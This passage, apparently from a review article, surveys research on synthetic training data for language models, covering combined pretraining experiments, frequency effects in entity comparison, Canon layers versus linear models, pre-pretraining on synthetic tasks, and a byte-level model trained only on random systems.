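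The experiment closest to a synthetic testbed replaced 0.09% of the training text with artificial maths problems. This clearly improved few-shot accuracy on such problems, including some that needed slightly more steps than any in training. Earlier researchers had seen a similar improvement on longer problems in GPT-2 models trained only on such problems, so the finding carried over to a model trained almost entirely on ordinary text. The smallest of the four models did not learn the skill.

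Another experiment added texts about fictional people and things to the training data. Every 1,000 steps, an algorithm tested the model on these facts and adjusted how often they appeared in the data that followed. By the end, the model correctly answered 25% of questions about these facts without demonstrations.

Combining experiments is only valid if they do not affect one another. Bordt and Pawelczyk define ten experiments as independent if the outcome of each has the same distribution whichever of the others are present. Checking this directly would require training on all 1,024 combinations. Instead, for each experiment, they trained a checkpoint of the ordinary model for a few more steps, with that experiment's material making up about 1% of the data, and then measured the outcomes of all ten experiments.

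To confirm that the method can detect interference, they applied it to benchmark questions. Training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 percentage points. They found no such effects between their own experiments, although the method did not suit the one on verbatim memorisation. All five of their attempts to replicate earlier studies succeeded. On 10,000 questions unrelated to the experiments, the altered model scored 55.15% and the ordinary one 55.51%.

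These checks are reassuring, but a few steps of extra training could miss interactions that build up slowly. Bordt and Pawelczyk also warn against combining experiments that target similar behaviour or change a large share of the data. None of the ten experiments tested in-context learning directly. A test of it with ciphers or invented words would need little text and could share a run with unrelated experiments. Changing how often ordinary text repeats itself would affect the whole corpus, so it would still need its own run.

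### Small interventions and large checkpoints

It takes less compute to intervene in small models and then look for the same pattern in the public checkpoints of large ones. Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, using questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. They are a different team from the one that designed the character-labelling task. The prompts contain no demonstrations and the answers depend on stored facts, so the study is more relevant to the method than to in-context learning.

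The researchers describe a model's choice between two items with a logistic regression:

log odds of choosing item 1 = b + w_f · ln(c₁/c₂) + w_v · ln(v₁/v₂)

Here c is how often each item has appeared in training so far, v is its true value (such as a country's area), and b is a preference for the item in one position. France appears about 212 million times in the OLMo-2 training data and Brazil about 67 million times, so frequency favours France even though Brazil is larger. At each checkpoint, the researchers removed one term at a time from the regression and measured how much worse it predicted the model's answers.

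For the small-scale part, Chan and colleagues trained models with 163 million weights on 1.1 billion tokens. Most of this was ordinary text, but it included a varying share of artificial sentences that stated correct comparisons:

| Share of comparison sentences | What the model relied on, in order |
|---|---|
| 0% or 0.01% | Frequency, then position |
| 0.1% | Frequency, then position, then the true values from about step 2,500 |
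| 1% | Frequency, then the true values within 1,000 steps |

They also selected text so that all countries appeared about equally often. Models trained on this text relied less on frequency and learned the correct comparison sooner. This is causal evidence that skewed frequencies drive the first stage, although selecting different documents also changes the subject matter of the training text.

The same order appeared in OLMo-2 models trained without the artificial sentences. On country area, the 1B and 7B models kept the preference for a position throughout training, while the 13B model began to use the true values after about a trillion tokens and the 32B model after about 400 billion. At the 32B model's first checkpoint, frequency was the main influence in 15 of 18 versions of the task, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller item. Choosing the more common item is usually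 wrong in those nine, so partial knowledge of the answers does not explain the result.

The order of the stages therefore transfers well. The evidence that thresholds transfer is weaker, because success required more comparison sentences in the small models but more parameters in the OLMo-2 models. The artificial sentences also matched the test's wording exactly, so the small models were trained much more directly on the task than any OLMo-2 model. Chan and colleagues could not change the large models' training data, so they have no causal evidence at that scale.

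### Choosing an architecture on artificial tasks

Synthetic testbeds would be useful in practice if they could show which architectures work best in large models, even if the large models used different internal mechanisms. Earlier experiments on artificial tasks, with models under 100 million parameters, had suggested which architectures should do best. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) tested whether this held at larger scale with 64 pretraining runs, using models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters trained on one or two trillion tokens of web text.

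One prediction was that transformers would benefit from "Canon layers", which mix each position's vector h with those of the three positions before it:

h′ₜ = hₜ + w₀⊙hₜ + w₁⊙hₜ₋₁ + w₂⊙hₜ₋₂ + w₃⊙hₜ₋₃

The w's are learned vectors, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. A standard transformer has to use attention even to fetch information from the previous token. Canon layers supply that information directly, much as Olsson and colleagues' altered keys did for induction heads. The layers increase the number of weights by at most 0.15%.

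The prediction held in all four combinations of model size and training length, where even the worst run with Canon layers beat the best run without them in average score across 13 benchmarks. The gain was 0.8 to 1.5 points. At 8 billion weights, the Canon model reached the ordinary model's final score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with about 30% fewer training tokens. The Canon models also used a different form of position encoding, so the gains can't be attributed to Canon layers alone.

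An earlier comparison on 100 billion tokens of real text showed no clear benefit, because the differences were smaller than the variation between repeated runs. Results on the artificial tasks predicted the outcome of the large runs better than a medium-sized experiment on natural text did.

The second prediction from the artificial tasks was that linear models would be poor at retrieving information from their context. These models compress all earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory instead of keeping each one available. The best linear model with 8 billion weights still averaged 68.2 on the 13 benchmarks, compared with 67.7 for the transformer with Canon layers and 66.9 for the one without.

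Allen-Zhu checked this with five sentences that each gave a person's birth year, spread through unrelated Wikipedia text. The model then had to state the first person's year, which it could guess 20% of the time:

| Unrelated tokens | 8B transformers | 8B linear models |
|---|---|---|
| None | At least 99.1% | At least 99.1% |
| 500 | At least 99.5% | 94.9% to 98.2% |
| 2,000 | Above 97% | At most 68.2% |
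| 4,000 | 94.6% with Canon layers | At most 50.2% |

These models' memories can hold far more than five names and years. Allen-Zhu therefore suspects that the models struggle to learn what to keep, since the question comes only at the end. Standard benchmarks mostly test stored knowledge and did not reveal the weakness.

Allen-Zhu lists seven findings from the artificial tasks. Five held in the large runs, and the evidence for a sixth comes from smaller runs whose results are unpublished. The seventh, that linear models learn to combine several retrieved facts more slowly than transformers, could not be tested because almost no model could combine even two facts without writing out its reasoning. When one person's birth year was given only as "the same year as" another's, the 8B transformers were right about half the time, compared with 33% for guessing, and the other models scored close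 to chance.

These large, carefully matched runs are the strongest evidence that synthetic testbeds can guide the design of language models. But the same researcher developed the artificial tasks and tested the predictions. The predictions also concern which design learns a skill better, so they are not evidence that large and small models use the same algorithm.

### Synthetic practice before real text

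If synthetic tasks teach skills that language models need, training on them first, which researchers call pre-pretraining, should make text easier to learn. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) examines two popular kinds of synthetic data. One consists of strings of brackets in which every opening bracket must eventually be closed. The other comes from neural cellular automata, which are grids of symbols that change step by step under a hidden rule that the model has to infer from earlier grids.

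One study first reproduced a published gain from training on synthetic data before text. A model with 400 million weights trained on 164 million tokens from cellular automata, then on about 9 billion tokens of web text. Its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) was 5.4% lower than that of a model trained only on the text. The researchers then changed only the spread of the random values that the token embeddings start from, reducing it from 1 to 0.02. This improved the text-only model by 9.0% and made the two models indistinguishable, so the apparent benefit of the synthetic data had depended on poor initial values for the embeddings.

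Stern and colleagues next tuned each method on a model with 336 million weights. When synthetic training was added to a fixed amount of text, it still helped with 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit was gone by a billion. When synthetic training and text shared a fixed computing budget, the combination never gave a lower loss than text alone. Even with only 100 million tokens of text available, repeating the text worked better than using part of the budget for synthetic data. Synthetic training also showed no advantage in a larger test with 881 million weights and 50 billion tokens.

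Forgetting may be part of the reason. The models' loss on the synthetic data began to rise as soon as training switched to ordinary text. Keeping synthetic data at 5% of every batch throughout training prevented the rise but did not significantly improve predictions on text.

These results conflict less than they seem to with *From Copying to Composition*, where a model quickly learned to combine word endings from a small share of artificial documents in its training data. That study tested one narrow skill, while Stern and colleagues mainly measured loss on general text, which could hide a gain in few-shot learning. At the smallest compute budget, one synthetic dataset that made the model practise looking up earlier definitions raised its score on a broad set of 22 benchmarks from 0.088 to 0.108, but a control with extra natural text instead reached 0.106.

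Small experiments on natural text can therefore underestimate or overestimate an improvement. Allen-Zhu's medium-sized comparison did not show an improvement that appeared with more training, and Stern and colleagues found an improvement that disappeared with more text.

### Reading text without training on any

In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a model with about 300 million weights on 150 billion tokens from randomly generated systems and no natural text. Each system had 8 to 32 variables that influenced one another through a random network, and 8 of them determined the next token. Some variables changed at every step and others only every few steps, which created patterns at several distances. Every training sequence came from a new system, so the model could predict well only by inferring the current system from earlier tokens.

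The tokens were bytes, the units in which computers store text, so the researchers could give the trained model real text without changing its weights. Guessing evenly among the 256 possible bytes gives a loss of 8 bits per byte. On Wikipedia articles in six languages, the model's loss fell steadily with more context, to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte after a million bytes, or about 200,000 words of English. The loss differed between languages partly because a character takes one byte in English and three in Hindi.

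The model also predicted six other kinds of data better than standard compression methods. It needed 1.54 bits per byte on source code, compared with 1.82 for the best of the three compressors tested, but was only slightly ahead on DNA, at 1.94 against 1.99. It predicted some number sequences with simple rules almost perfectly. On the binary digits of π it did no better than chance, as expected, because the earlier digits don't show how to calculate the next.

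Unlike the GINC models, which failed on new topics, this model adapted to languages it had never seen. One likely reason is task diversity. GINC had five topics, far below the threshold that Raventós and colleagues found for regression, while Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich used a new system for every sequence. Their model also trained on thousands of times as much data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of diversity. They also chose the settings of their random systems by how well the resulting models predicted natural text, so the training data was not independent of language.

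The falling loss on Wikipedia is more like the token-loss difference than few-shot accuracy, because a model can lower it by learning spelling and common words without learning to follow demonstrations. In the closest thing to a few-shot test, the model had to pick the larger of two three-digit numbers. After 8,192 examples, far more than a few-shot prompt usually contains, it was right 97% of the time when one number was half the other, but only 68% when they differed by about a fifteenth.

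Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich suggest mixing their artificial sequences with real text to strengthen in-context learning in ordinary language models. Stern and colleagues' results from training on mixed data are a reason for caution, but they used different synthetic data and did not isolate few-shot learning.
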